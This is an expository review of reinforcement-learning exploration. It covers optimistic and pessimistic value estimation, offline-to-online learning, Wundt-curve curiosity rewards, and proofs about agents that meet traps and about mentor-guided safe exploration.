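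Underestimation is also a problem because it can lead the agent to explore too little. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) calls this "pessimistic underexploration" and uses two actors to make the agent's behaviour more varied.

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank the actor to as little as 1 per cent of its normal size in simulated control tasks. They found that the critics then underestimated values more and the actor collected worse data. A full-sized actor trained on a small actor's data also did worse, so the smaller network was not the only cause. Replacing the usual minimum of the two critics' estimates with their average or maximum often improved the small actors a lot, and on one task a small actor trained this way beat a full-sized actor trained with the minimum.

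Sun and colleagues combine caution and optimism instead. They train three critics on the same experience, one with 0.5 added to every reward, one with 0.5 subtracted, and one with the rewards unchanged. They update the actor using one critic, chosen at random each time. This did better than TD3, a standard algorithm that uses the minimum of two critics, on all five simulated movement tasks they tried.

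### Learning from a fixed dataset

The case for pessimism is stronger in *offline reinforcement learning*, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. For example, a hospital might want to learn a treatment policy from its records without experimenting on patients. If the agent overestimates a treatment that doctors rarely used, it can't correct the estimate by trying the treatment.

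*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which standard algorithms learned from a fixed dataset and performed worse than the policy that had collected it, even when that policy was mediocre. More data widened the gap. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that an agent can abandon the best policy even when the dataset contains it, because some poorly tested action looks better.

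The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as:

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ is larger when the data leave more uncertainty about the action. For slot machines, this means choosing the machine with the highest lower limit instead of the highest upper limit. In the UCB1 example, the optimist played machine B because its upper limit was higher. The pessimist plays machine A because its lower limit is 0.30 after 100 plays, while B's is −1.02 after 4.

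*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) does something similar with neural networks. During training, it lowers the value estimates for actions the current policy would choose and raises those for actions in the dataset, so an action that looks good only because of an estimation error loses its advantage.

Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without pessimism, the guarantees require data that cover every policy the agent might consider, whereas a pessimistic agent can do about as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

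But pessimism isn't better by every measure. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, point out that on slot-machine problems, both rules have close to the lowest possible worst-case regret for a single choice from a fixed dataset. Pessimism has the advantage when regret is measured against the policy that collected the data, which matters to anyone replacing a policy that already works reasonably well. Suppose the dataset has 9,999 plays of one machine and one play of another. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimist's expected loss against the data-collecting policy is at most about 0.01, while the optimist's can be about 1.

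Whether optimism or pessimism is better depends on whether the agent can use what it learns from one choice in later ones. Suppose a known machine pays 0.6 every time, and an untried machine has a 0.3 probability of being one that always pays 1 and otherwise never pays. With one play left, the untried machine is worth 0.3 on average and the known machine is worth 0.6. With T plays left, the agent can try the new machine once and switch to the known one if it pays nothing, which is worth 0.72T − 0.42 on average. This is more than the 0.6T from always playing the known machine when at least four plays are left.

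If the gambler can't go back, the new machine is worth 0.3T and is never the better choice. A trap is like a fixed dataset in this respect, because the agent finds out what the corridor is like but has no later decision in which to use the information.

### Moving from old data to new experience

Many systems now learn first from a dataset and then by acting, so they eventually need to become less cautious. Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm for slot-machine problems, OTO, uses an exploration budget to decide when. Each cautious play adds to the budget, and the algorithm makes an optimistic play only when the budget is positive. It also counts what future cautious plays would add, so it can explore earlier if it has many plays left. Sentenac and colleagues prove that OTO does nearly as well as the better of the cautious and optimistic rules over any number of plays.

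A neural-network critic that has learned to be pessimistic may also be slow to recover. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, describe a "downward spiral" that begins when the agent starts acting and meets situations slightly different from those in the dataset. The critic gives these situations very low values, which bootstrapping then spreads to familiar ones. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rate of an agent using CQL fell to nearly zero after it stopped training on the old data, and never recovered.

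Their solution is to let the pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps without changing it, then switch to a standard algorithm without the offline penalty. They tested this on a robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame. The arm succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts after offline training and in all 20 after another 18 minutes. Collecting the first 5,000 steps took 11 of those minutes.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the early collapse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, blame the old critic and replace it with a new one, trained briefly before the agent starts acting. On a simulated puzzle, this raised one algorithm's success rate from under 0.4 to about 0.7, though it made little difference on many other tasks. Islam, Obando-Ceron and Precup (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, find a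 problem on the actor's side. If the agent keeps training its model of past behaviour on its own narrow new experience, the model loses the variety in the old data. Freezing that model improved results across seven groups of tasks.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, also focus on the actor. They found that neither an initial period with an unchanged policy, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, nor slower changes in the critic reliably prevented a collapse. Keeping CQL's full penalty often lowered final performance. Their method penalises the actor for moving away from the pretrained policy, reduces this penalty steadily to zero, and keeps only a small part of CQL's penalty on the critic. It had the best average final success rate over six simulated tasks and much smaller early drops. It did not help on a harder maze or on a task where the pretrained policy almost always failed, since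 there was little good behaviour to protect.

The best balance also depends on whether the environment has changed since data collection. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained with different amounts of pessimism. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic did best when gravity, friction and rewards changed. The proposed method, HiP3, therefore keeps several policies and learns which to use in each state, using an optimistic selection rule similar to UCB1.

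HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. The next best method in the main comparison, which learned from scratch without the old data, scored 71.9 and 59.4. But AWAC, an older method that stays close to the actions in the data, beat HiP3 on all three tasks when they were unchanged and the dataset included expert behaviour.

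## Can one curiosity reward make moderate novelty attractive and extreme novelty aversive?

An exploration bonus draws an agent towards anything new, and a novelty penalty drives it away. A single reward could do both if it rose with novelty up to a point and then fell below zero. This shape is called the *Wundt curve*, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Wilhelm Wundt.

### From strong sensations to new ones

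Wundt's own rule was about the strength of a sensation. According to *Computational Curiosity* (Wu, 2015), he held that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium strength and unpleasant when too strong. For example, warm water is pleasant, but scalding water hurts. In a case like this, the strength of the sensation is also a good guide to how harmful the stimulus is.

Daniel Berlyne extended the rule to novelty in 1960. He argued that a thing stimulates people more if it is new, complex or uncertain, or if it provokes conflicting responses. A thing is more novel to a person if they have met it less often or less recently, or if it is less like things they know. Too little stimulation causes boredom, too much causes anxiety, and only a medium amount causes curiosity.

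Accounts of Berlyne's theory differ on how people respond to the anxiety. Wu describes aversion or withdrawal, while *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (Sun, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes a person investigating the strange thing to get rid of the feeling. Leaving and investigating can both relieve discomfort, so a theory in which extreme novelty is unpleasant doesn't necessarily imply that people will avoid it.

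Psychologists still use the idea. Gustafsson, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Burdett argue in *A shared "optimal-level of arousal"* (2024) for an updated version in which the effect also depends on the context and on how much a stimulus can change a person's mood.

### One sigmoid minus another

A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped function that climbs from zero to a fixed height. The usual computer version of the Wundt curve, which Wu traces to the design researcher Rob Saunders, subtracts one sigmoid from another:

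H(n) = R / (1 + e^(−ρ(n − r))) − P / (1 + e^(−ρ(n − p)))

Here n is the novelty, R is the height of the reward and P is the height of the punishment. Each sigmoid reaches half its height at its centre, r for the reward and p for the punishment, and ρ sets how steeply it rises. Because p is greater than r, the punishment takes effect only at higher novelty.

Suppose the reward has height 1 and centre 0.3, the punishment has height 1.5 and centre 0.7, and the slope is 10.

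| Novelty | Reward | Punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.32 |

The total peaks at about 0.71 and drops below zero at a novelty of about 0.77. It can go negative only because the punishment's height is greater than the reward's. If both heights were 1, the punishment could cancel the reward but never exceed it.

A negative total may not keep the agent away, because novelty fades with exposure. Suppose a strange object starts at a novelty of 0.9 and loses 0.1 for every step the agent spends with it. The agent then receives rewards of −0.32, −0.10, 0.23, 0.55, 0.70 and so on. If it foresees this and has a discount factor of 0.9, it gains about 1.2 compared with staying with something completely familiar, so it approaches at once. With a discount factor of 0.6, it loses about 0.1 and stays away.

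In the corridor example, a risk-neutral agent enters if the probability q of a trap is below 0.5. If the corridor's novelty fades in the same way and the agent adds this curiosity reward to the task reward, the threshold rises to about 0.56. So although the curiosity reward punishes extreme novelty, it makes this patient agent slightly more willing to enter than it would be without curiosity.

An agent without foresight that learns only from the rewards it has already received may instead retreat after the first unpleasant step and never reach the pleasant part. The same curve can therefore produce either the investigation or the withdrawal described in the two accounts of Berlyne.

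### Curious designers

Saunders and John Gero built this kind of curiosity into programs that search for interesting designs. *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that explored the geometric patterns a spirograph can draw. The agent sorted the patterns with a self-organising map, a neural network that arranges typical examples so that similar ones are close together. A new pattern's novelty was its pixel-by-pixel difference from the closest example. When novelty was high, the agent made smaller changes to the spirograph's settings, so it spent more time in regions with varied patterns.

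In a second experiment, a society of agents looked for novelty in computer-generated images. Each agent's curve peaked at its preferred level of novelty, which varied from agent to agent.

*Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds* (Merrick, 2008) reports that Saunders and Gero evaluated their agents by charting novelty over time and showing that the agents kept finding new designs. That was a reasonable measure for a design program. An image can be too strange to be interesting, but it can't injure the agent, so the falling half of the curve reflected the agent's taste here.

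### Curious game characters

Kathryn Merrick and Mary Lou Maher used the curve to control background characters, such as blacksmiths and carpenters, in online games. These characters usually follow fixed rules. Merrick and Maher wanted them to find their own occupations, so they made curiosity the characters' only reward.

A character's curiosity responds to events, which are changes from one moment to the next, such as iron ore appearing in its inventory. A self-organising map groups similar events, and each group's novelty N changes according to a model of *habituation*, the process by which an animal stops responding to something that keeps happening:

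τ dN/dt = α [N(0) − N(t)] − ς(t)

The first term on the right moves novelty back towards its starting value, and ς, the strength of the stimulus, lowers it. A larger τ slows both changes. Merrick set α to 1.05. If N(0) and ς are both 1, novelty falls towards about 0.05 while the event keeps happening and recovers towards 1 once it stops. A task that has become boring can therefore become interesting again after a break.

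The character feeds N into the Wundt curve and uses the result as its reward. Merrick writes that low interest in very new events "can be thought of as caution in unfamiliar situations". But in the experiments, the reward and the punishment both had a height of 1. With Merrick's settings, the curve peaks at about 0.99, and an event of maximum novelty earns about 0.007, exactly the same as a completely familiar event. The characters therefore had no more reason to avoid extremely new events than completely familiar ones.

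Merrick tested the characters in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop. The village offered 53 tasks. A task counted as learned once the number of actions a character needed for it became steady over 20 repetitions. Curious characters learned about 20 tasks in 50,000 steps, while characters rewarded for one randomly chosen goal at a time learned about 5. Characters with identical programs also took up different trades. One spent most of its time mining ore and forging weapons, and another cut timber and made furniture.

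This is good evidence that curiosity produces more varied behaviour than random goals. It is weak evidence about the falling half of the curve, because Merrick did not test characters whose reward kept rising with novelty.

In a second experiment, monsters appeared halfway through and broke the forge and the lathe. The curious characters learned between 7 and 12 new behaviours, including killing monsters, running away from them and running towards them. The characters sensed only their location, inventory and the objects in view. Because they couldn't sense their own health, a monster was just a source of new events, and running towards one could be as rewarding as running away.

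In *Modelling Motivation for Experience-Based Attention Focus in Reinforcement Learning*, Merrick (2007) found that the characters adapted best when she added a second motive, *competence*. This motive applied a Wundt curve to the character's learning error instead of to novelty, which rewarded tasks the character had partly learned. Characters with this motive also coped better with more complex environments than those with interest alone.

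### What "anxiety" means in these models

Wu and Chunyan Miao described the two sides of the curve as two principles, *avoidance of boredom* and *avoidance of anxiety*. Wu's book uses them to classify models of curiosity. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors avoids only boredom, since the reward keeps growing as things get less predictable. Saunders and Gero's agents avoid both, as do Merrick and Maher's.

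Wu also classifies several models without a Wundt curve as avoiding anxiety. One of them, which Jan Storck and colleagues published in 1995, rewards the agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs. Pure noise changes them very little, so the agent stops seeking it out. Wu counts this as avoiding anxiety because noise is too unpredictable to learn from. "Anxiety" in this classification can therefore mean only unpredictability, so a perfectly predictable cliff doesn't cause it.

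Wu used a broader model of curiosity to build a classifier and a recommendation system, neither of which could be harmed by its own choices. The classifier outperformed popular alternatives on standard tests, and the recommendation system made more varied suggestions while staying accurate enough.

### Inverted Us that nobody built in

Several theories produce a preference for moderate novelty without putting a curve into the reward. In the *learning progress* theory, the agent's reward is the recent drop in its prediction error:

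reward = earlier error − current error

Suppose a robot has three toys and is rewarded by how much its prediction error falls. Its error on the first toy has settled at 0.02, its error on the second has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, and its error on the third stays at 0.9 because that toy behaves at random. The rewards are 0, 0.3 and 0, so the robot plays with the second toy and will move on when its error there stops falling.

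*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that learned in this way in the Playground Experiment. It chose the actions that most improved its predictions of their effects. It first practised the activity it was learning fastest, then switched to the next most promising one when progress levelled off. It therefore developed in an orderly sequence that nobody had programmed. People may work similarly. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports evidence that people are motivated more by how fast uncertainty falls than by uncertainty itself.

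If something is very strange but easy to learn, the Wundt curve punishes the agent for approaching it, whereas learning progress rewards the agent for as long as its predictions keep improving.

*Information gain*, the reward in Storck's model, also produces an inverted U. A single step into the corridor reveals whether it is a trap, so the expected gain is 1 bit if q is 0.5, 0.47 bits if q is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero if the agent is already certain. An agent rewarded only for information gain therefore has the same incentive to enter a corridor that is 90 per cent likely to be safe as one that is 90 per cent likely to be a trap.

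It is hard to tell from behaviour which of these rewards people respond to, because a strange object is usually surprising and informative at the same time. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo note in *Quantifying Curiosity* that earlier research typically confounded the two.

Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, start from what curiosity is for. They suppose that a person will need to respond correctly to various things in the future. The person will need thing k with probability p, and after h exposures to it knows the right response with probability 1 − e^(−h). The value of the person's knowledge is the sum of p(1 − e^(−h)) over all things. Curiosity about k is the rate at which one more exposure would raise that value:

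curiosity = p e^(−h)

If p does not depend on past exposure, curiosity is highest for things the person has never met and falls as exposure increases. But people often meet a thing repeatedly because it is common where they live, which also makes them more likely to need it again. If p is proportional to h, curiosity is proportional to h e^(−h). It is zero with no exposure, peaks at h = 1, when the person is 63 per cent likely to know the response, and then declines. On this account, people ignore what is completely new because they will probably never need it.

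Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions. Participants rated how confident they were of each answer and how curious they were about it. They could then wait ten seconds to reveal any answer before a final quiz that paid 8 cents per correct answer. One group knew the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about, while the other knew it would pick questions at random.

People in the first group were most likely to reveal answers they were moderately confident about, while people in the second mostly revealed the answers they were least confident about. The inverted U largely disappeared when the incentives changed, which a fixed curve can't explain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the analysis left out 78 of the 298 participants for revealing almost everything or almost nothing, and a weak inverted U may have remained in the second group (p = 0.09).

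People may also avoid uncertain things to save effort. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* found that when participants were very uncertain overall, they avoided the objects they knew least about and studied more familiar ones. They gathered information more slowly but decided faster, and they learned just as well.

None of these explanations involves fear. They may account for much of the human preference for moderate novelty, but they explain neophobia less well. Dubey and Griffiths's formula never goes below zero, and learning progress on an incomprehensible object is about zero, so an agent with either reward would ignore the object. Lack of interest wouldn't explain why a new object beside familiar food delayed the birds in Miller and colleagues' study. Explaining that delay requires some penalty for going near the object, such as the punishment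 in a Wundt curve that drops below zero.

### New is not the same as harmful

The Wundt curve's weakness is that its only input is novelty. The table applies the earlier example to four things an animal might meet.

| | Novelty | Curiosity reward | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy road it crosses every day | 0.1 | 0.12 | Yes |
| A poisonous berry much like an edible one | 0.5 | 0.70 | Yes |
| A hot-air balloon on the ground | 0.9 | −0.32 | No |
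| A predator of an unknown kind | 0.9 | −0.32 | Yes |

The berry gets nearly the highest reward possible, and the balloon gets the same punishment as the predator. Adjusting the curve can't make the balloon's reward differ from the predator's, because any function of novelty alone gives the same result for things that are equally new.

A designer could make the berry unattractive by starting the punishment at a lower level of novelty. Moving the punishment's centre from 0.7 to 0.4 changes the berry's reward to −0.22. But the highest reward on the curve then falls from 0.71 to about 0.10, so the agent loses most of its curiosity about harmless things too.

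The best reply is that novelty may be the agent's only evidence of danger. An animal has survived everything it knows well, so familiar things are mostly safe, and things that resemble them probably are too. It has no such evidence about something unlike anything it has met. If harm carries a penalty of 15, and its probability rises along an S-shaped curve from zero for familiar things to one in ten for the strangest, then the expected penalty rises from 0 to 1.5, just like the punishment in the example. In effect, the designer has used the second sigmoid to write a prior belief about danger into the reward.

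This makes the curve a sensible rule of thumb wherever danger increases with novelty. It works without any experience of harm, which matters if the first encounter may be fatal. It would also explain why the migratory birds in Miller and colleagues' study were warier of new objects than the resident birds.

But the Wundt curve doesn't change with experience, as a belief can. Suppose an agent starts with a belief worth ten past encounters with very strange things, one of them harmful. After another hundred encounters without harm, it puts the risk at 1 in 110. The expected harm drops from 1.5 to about 0.14, below the reward of 1, so strange things become attractive. An agent with the Wundt curve would still get a reward of −0.32 from the next strange thing. The curve also doesn't take into account better evidence of harm, such as a bad smell or another animal's alarm call.

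Sun, Qian and Miao describe the curve as the combined effect of a reward system and an anxiety system. A designer can keep these two opposing systems but give their sigmoids different inputs. The first could still depend on novelty, while the second depended on an estimate of harm, such as a learned prediction of catastrophe. The balloon and the predator would then get different rewards even though they are equally new. The agent would still add the two terms into one reward, but the term that kept it away from the predator would be a response to danger and no longer a form of curiosity.

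## What becomes of a curious agent when mistakes cannot be undone?

An environment is *ergodic* if an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. The route may be long, but the agent can recover from any mistake. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, which rules out danger by definition. In an ergodic world, a rover can climb out of every crater, so careless exploration can at worst waste time.

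Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, argue that assuming an ergodic world is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm built for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one built for an ergodic world doesn't account for irreversible failure, so it can fail completely where traps exist. They prove that without the ergodicity assumption, an agent with even a modest guarantee of eventual success will be ruined.

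### A modest promise

In 2011, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined a guarantee called *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its situation at the time. A weaker version requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, approaches zero.

This is much easier to achieve than low regret because of the words "from wherever the agent then is". As with the R-MAX guarantee, an agent stuck in a trap still meets the criterion.

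Even so, an agent that keeps the promise must go through the door in the corridor example. If the corridor is good, an agent that stays in the room falls short by 10 forever, so it has to enter at some point. A bad corridor looks exactly the same until the agent enters, so the agent enters that one too. This argument does not depend on q, the probability that the corridor is a trap.

### Destroyed or incapacitated

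Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability, however small. For the weaker kind of optimality, the opportunities may continue, but not at a steady rate.

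An agent's own destruction is one mistake it cannot undo. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it survives only because it can no longer destroy itself. This does not hinder a chess program, but a person or an autopilot would have to lose access to a great deal to be incapacitated, since even a pen gives a psychiatric patient the means of self-harm.

The theorem needs the assumption that there is "no heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent in a heaven could safely stop exploring. The good corridor is a heaven because it gives the top reward of 2 at every step. Under this assumption, the agent can still get the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep interrupting it.

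The proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent has stepped up to a cliff edge 50 times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the cliff.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical so far, but in which the 51st visit to the edge brings maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate this world, so the promise covers it.
3. In the second world, the agent would keep passing up a heaven while earning less than the maximum. Its shortfall would never disappear, which breaks the promise.
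4. The agent must therefore return to the edge infinitely often. If each visit has at least a probability ε of killing it, its chance of surviving n visits is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 visits and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his place would have had to try it.

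The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it could be centuries away. It also assumes that the agent treats every computable world as possible, so the second step of the proof fails if a designer can rule out worlds where cliff edges lead to heaven. That doesn't make the usual methods safe, since researchers already knew that agents built for low regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps when there are any. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that aren't asymptotically optimal. One of these is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian planner, which may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

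### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose a different guarantee, that the agent will eventually do at least as well as a *mentor*, such as a human pilot or surgeon. Their agent, called Mentee, never explores by itself. It either follows the plan with the highest expected reward or lets the mentor choose the action. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control approaches zero.

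Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, was tested on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time, and about a fifth were traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also collected more than its mentor, while handing over control on only about 7 per cent of steps.

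The comparison with the other agents was uneven, because only Mentee had help from a mentor with information about where the traps were. Mentee's advantage over the mentor, which walked at random, is more informative. Mentee learned from the mentor where the rewards were and then went back to them.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But some dangerous plans are so complicated that a mentor would never carry them out and wouldn't recognise them when an agent began to. Mentee explores safely, but when it follows its own plan, a wrong belief about an unfamiliar place can still lead it into a trap.

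### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent's own plans cautious as well. Their agent considers many *world-models*, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by how probable they are, given its experience so far.
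2. It keeps the most probable one, then the next, and so on until those it has kept hold more than a share β of its belief.
3. It works out what each plan is worth in every world-model it has kept, and takes the lowest figure as the plan's value. It prefers the plan with the highest such value.
4. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs, and works out what the mentor would earn there. If this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

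Suppose β is 0.95 and the agent faces the corridor without a mentor. At q = 0.04, the agent assigns the good corridor a probability of 96 per cent. This exceeds β, so the agent ignores the bad corridor and goes in. At q = 0.05, the probability is exactly 95 per cent, which does not exceed β, so the agent considers both possibilities. Going in is then worth 0 in the worst case and staying is worth 10, so the agent stays. It enters only when q is below 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent.

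The agent uses probabilities only to check them against the cut-off, so it can be too cautious or not cautious enough. If the good corridor were worth 2,000 instead of 20, the agent would still refuse to go in at q = 0.05, even though going in would be worth 1,900 on average. More worryingly, if the bad corridor were worth −1,000, the agent would still go in at q = 0.04, even though the average would be about −21. A higher β makes the agent ignore fewer disasters, but it still ignores any whose probability is small enough.

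The agent can also find out about the corridor through a mentor. Cohen and Hutter put all values on a scale from 0 to 1, where the room is worth 0.5 and the good corridor 1. Suppose q is 0.3, the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to go in or stay, and the random margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent asks the mentor only when it draws the good corridor (probability 0.7), a mentor who enters (0.5) and a margin below 0.5 (0.25), so it has about a 9 per cent chance of asking at each step. If the mentor then stays in the room, the agent learns that the mentor stays, so it has no more reason to ask. It doesn't conclude that the corridor is bad, because it updates its beliefs about the mentor separately from its beliefs about the world.

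Cohen and Hutter prove that, at any level of pessimism β, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. At any β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

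### Respecting precedent

Their main safety result is about *unprecedented events*, meaning events that have never happened in the agent's experience. For almost any such event, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has caused it first. The event has to be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, but the designer doesn't have to describe it or even be able to recognise it.

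The proof reverses the heaven argument for asymptotically optimal agents, because a pessimistic agent has to act on the possibility that an untried action leads to hell rather than heaven. The agent's set of models includes a twin of the true world that is identical until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no experience can favour the true world over its twin. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the twin, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor.

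The probability that the agent breaks a precedent by its own choice is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent gave the twin before it had any experience. If w is one in a million, keeping this risk below 1 per cent requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred million. An agent that pessimistic would enter the corridor only if q were below one in a hundred million. A long opening period in which the mentor makes every choice can help, because it eliminates rival models and so raises the probability of both the true world and its twin.

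The theorem applies equally to good and bad novelties. The agent will probably never poison a river unless the mentor does so first, and the same is true of cleaning one up.

The agent also needs an enormous amount of computation, because it has to update its beliefs about a possibly infinite set of world-models and then compare plans in every model it keeps. Cohen and Hutter say this is practical only when the set of models is very simple. Their results on matching the mentor hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how long the agent takes to become competent.

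The proofs also assume that the true world is in the set of possibilities the agent considers. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) calls assumptions like this unrealistic for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than any agent inside it. A Bayesian agent whose models are all wrong can become confident in one of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal et al., 2026) studies this problem in settings where other actors may anticipate what the agent will do. Infra-Bayesian agents use sets of probability distributions as hypotheses, which can leave parts of the world unspecified, and plan for the worst case over those sets.

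### When pessimism goes too far

Engineers have long used simpler worst-case methods, which usually start from one reference model of the environment, allow for errors up to a certain size, and plan for the worst model in that range. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) instead uses a finite list of models, which lets a designer choose exactly which alternatives count as plausible. Cohen and Hutter object that methods based on a reference model need roughly correct probabilities everywhere, including in the failure states the agent is supposed to avoid. The agent could learn the probabilities in those states only by visiting them.

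The most extreme method, which Matthias Heger published in 1994, judges each action by the worst return that could follow. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in 2003 in which this much pessimism did more harm than good. One problem is that the rule ignores how likely the worst outcome is. If one route is fatal one time in ten and another one time in a million, their worst cases are the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer route.

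Gaskett proposed a milder rule. The agent assumes that at each future step, it will take the worst available action with some probability κ and the best one otherwise:

value of what follows = (1 − κ) × value of best action + κ × value of worst action

Suppose the agent already knows that the door of its room leads to a trap worth 0. With κ = 0, the room is worth 10 as before. With κ = 0.1, it is worth about 5.3, because the agent allows for the possibility that it will someday go through the door by mistake. With κ = 1, it is worth 1, because the agent expects to be in the trap at the next step. A room without the door would still be worth 10, so moderate pessimism of this kind keeps the agent away from places next to traps without making every place seem bad.

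In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel took another approach by restricting where the agent may explore. It can take an action only if it will probably be able to get back, so the part of the world it explores is probably ergodic. If the good corridor has a way back and the agent requires a 95 per cent chance of returning, it may go in when q is at most 0.05, almost exactly as the pessimistic agent does. But being unable to return isn't always bad. If the good corridor is also one-way, this agent never enters, even when it is certain that the corridor is good. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that the method has no regret bound.

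### How much help does an agent need?

Kosoy was the first to prove a regret bound for an agent that can ask for help in a world with traps. The bound requires an adviser who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state. The agent regularly picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the adviser acts.

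Each of Kosoy's hypotheses describes both the world and the adviser, so the agent can learn about the corridor from what the adviser does. Suppose the adviser would enter a good corridor 10 per cent of the time and would never enter a bad one. If the agent starts with a probability of q = 0.3 that the corridor is bad, and the adviser stays in the room 50 times, q rises to about 0.99. Cohen and Hutter's agent would learn nothing about the corridor from seeing the adviser stay in the room.

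If the agent plans sixteen times further ahead, the limit on its total regret grows about eightfold, while the limit on its requests for help from the adviser only about doubles. The adviser can be much worse than the agent eventually becomes, since an occasional good choice is enough to show that an action is safe. However, the proof covers only a finite number of hypotheses, states and actions.

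In a larger world, the agent may never see the same situation twice, so it has to generalise from the advice it has received. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually carry similar risks. They show that even with this assumption, any agent that asks the mentor less and less often can face a world in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would.

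Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups and picks the safe action in each group independently. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and the agent asks about 1,000 of them. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, but over a million steps the risks add up, and the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

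The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Under Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm, the agent predicts what the mentor would do and does it, but asks the mentor if the situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already shown it that action. Learning the pattern limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

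An agent could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to cover reward as well. Their agent learns only from the mentor's choices, so it never has to see its rewards, but unlike Kosoy's agent, it has no guarantee of surpassing a mediocre mentor.

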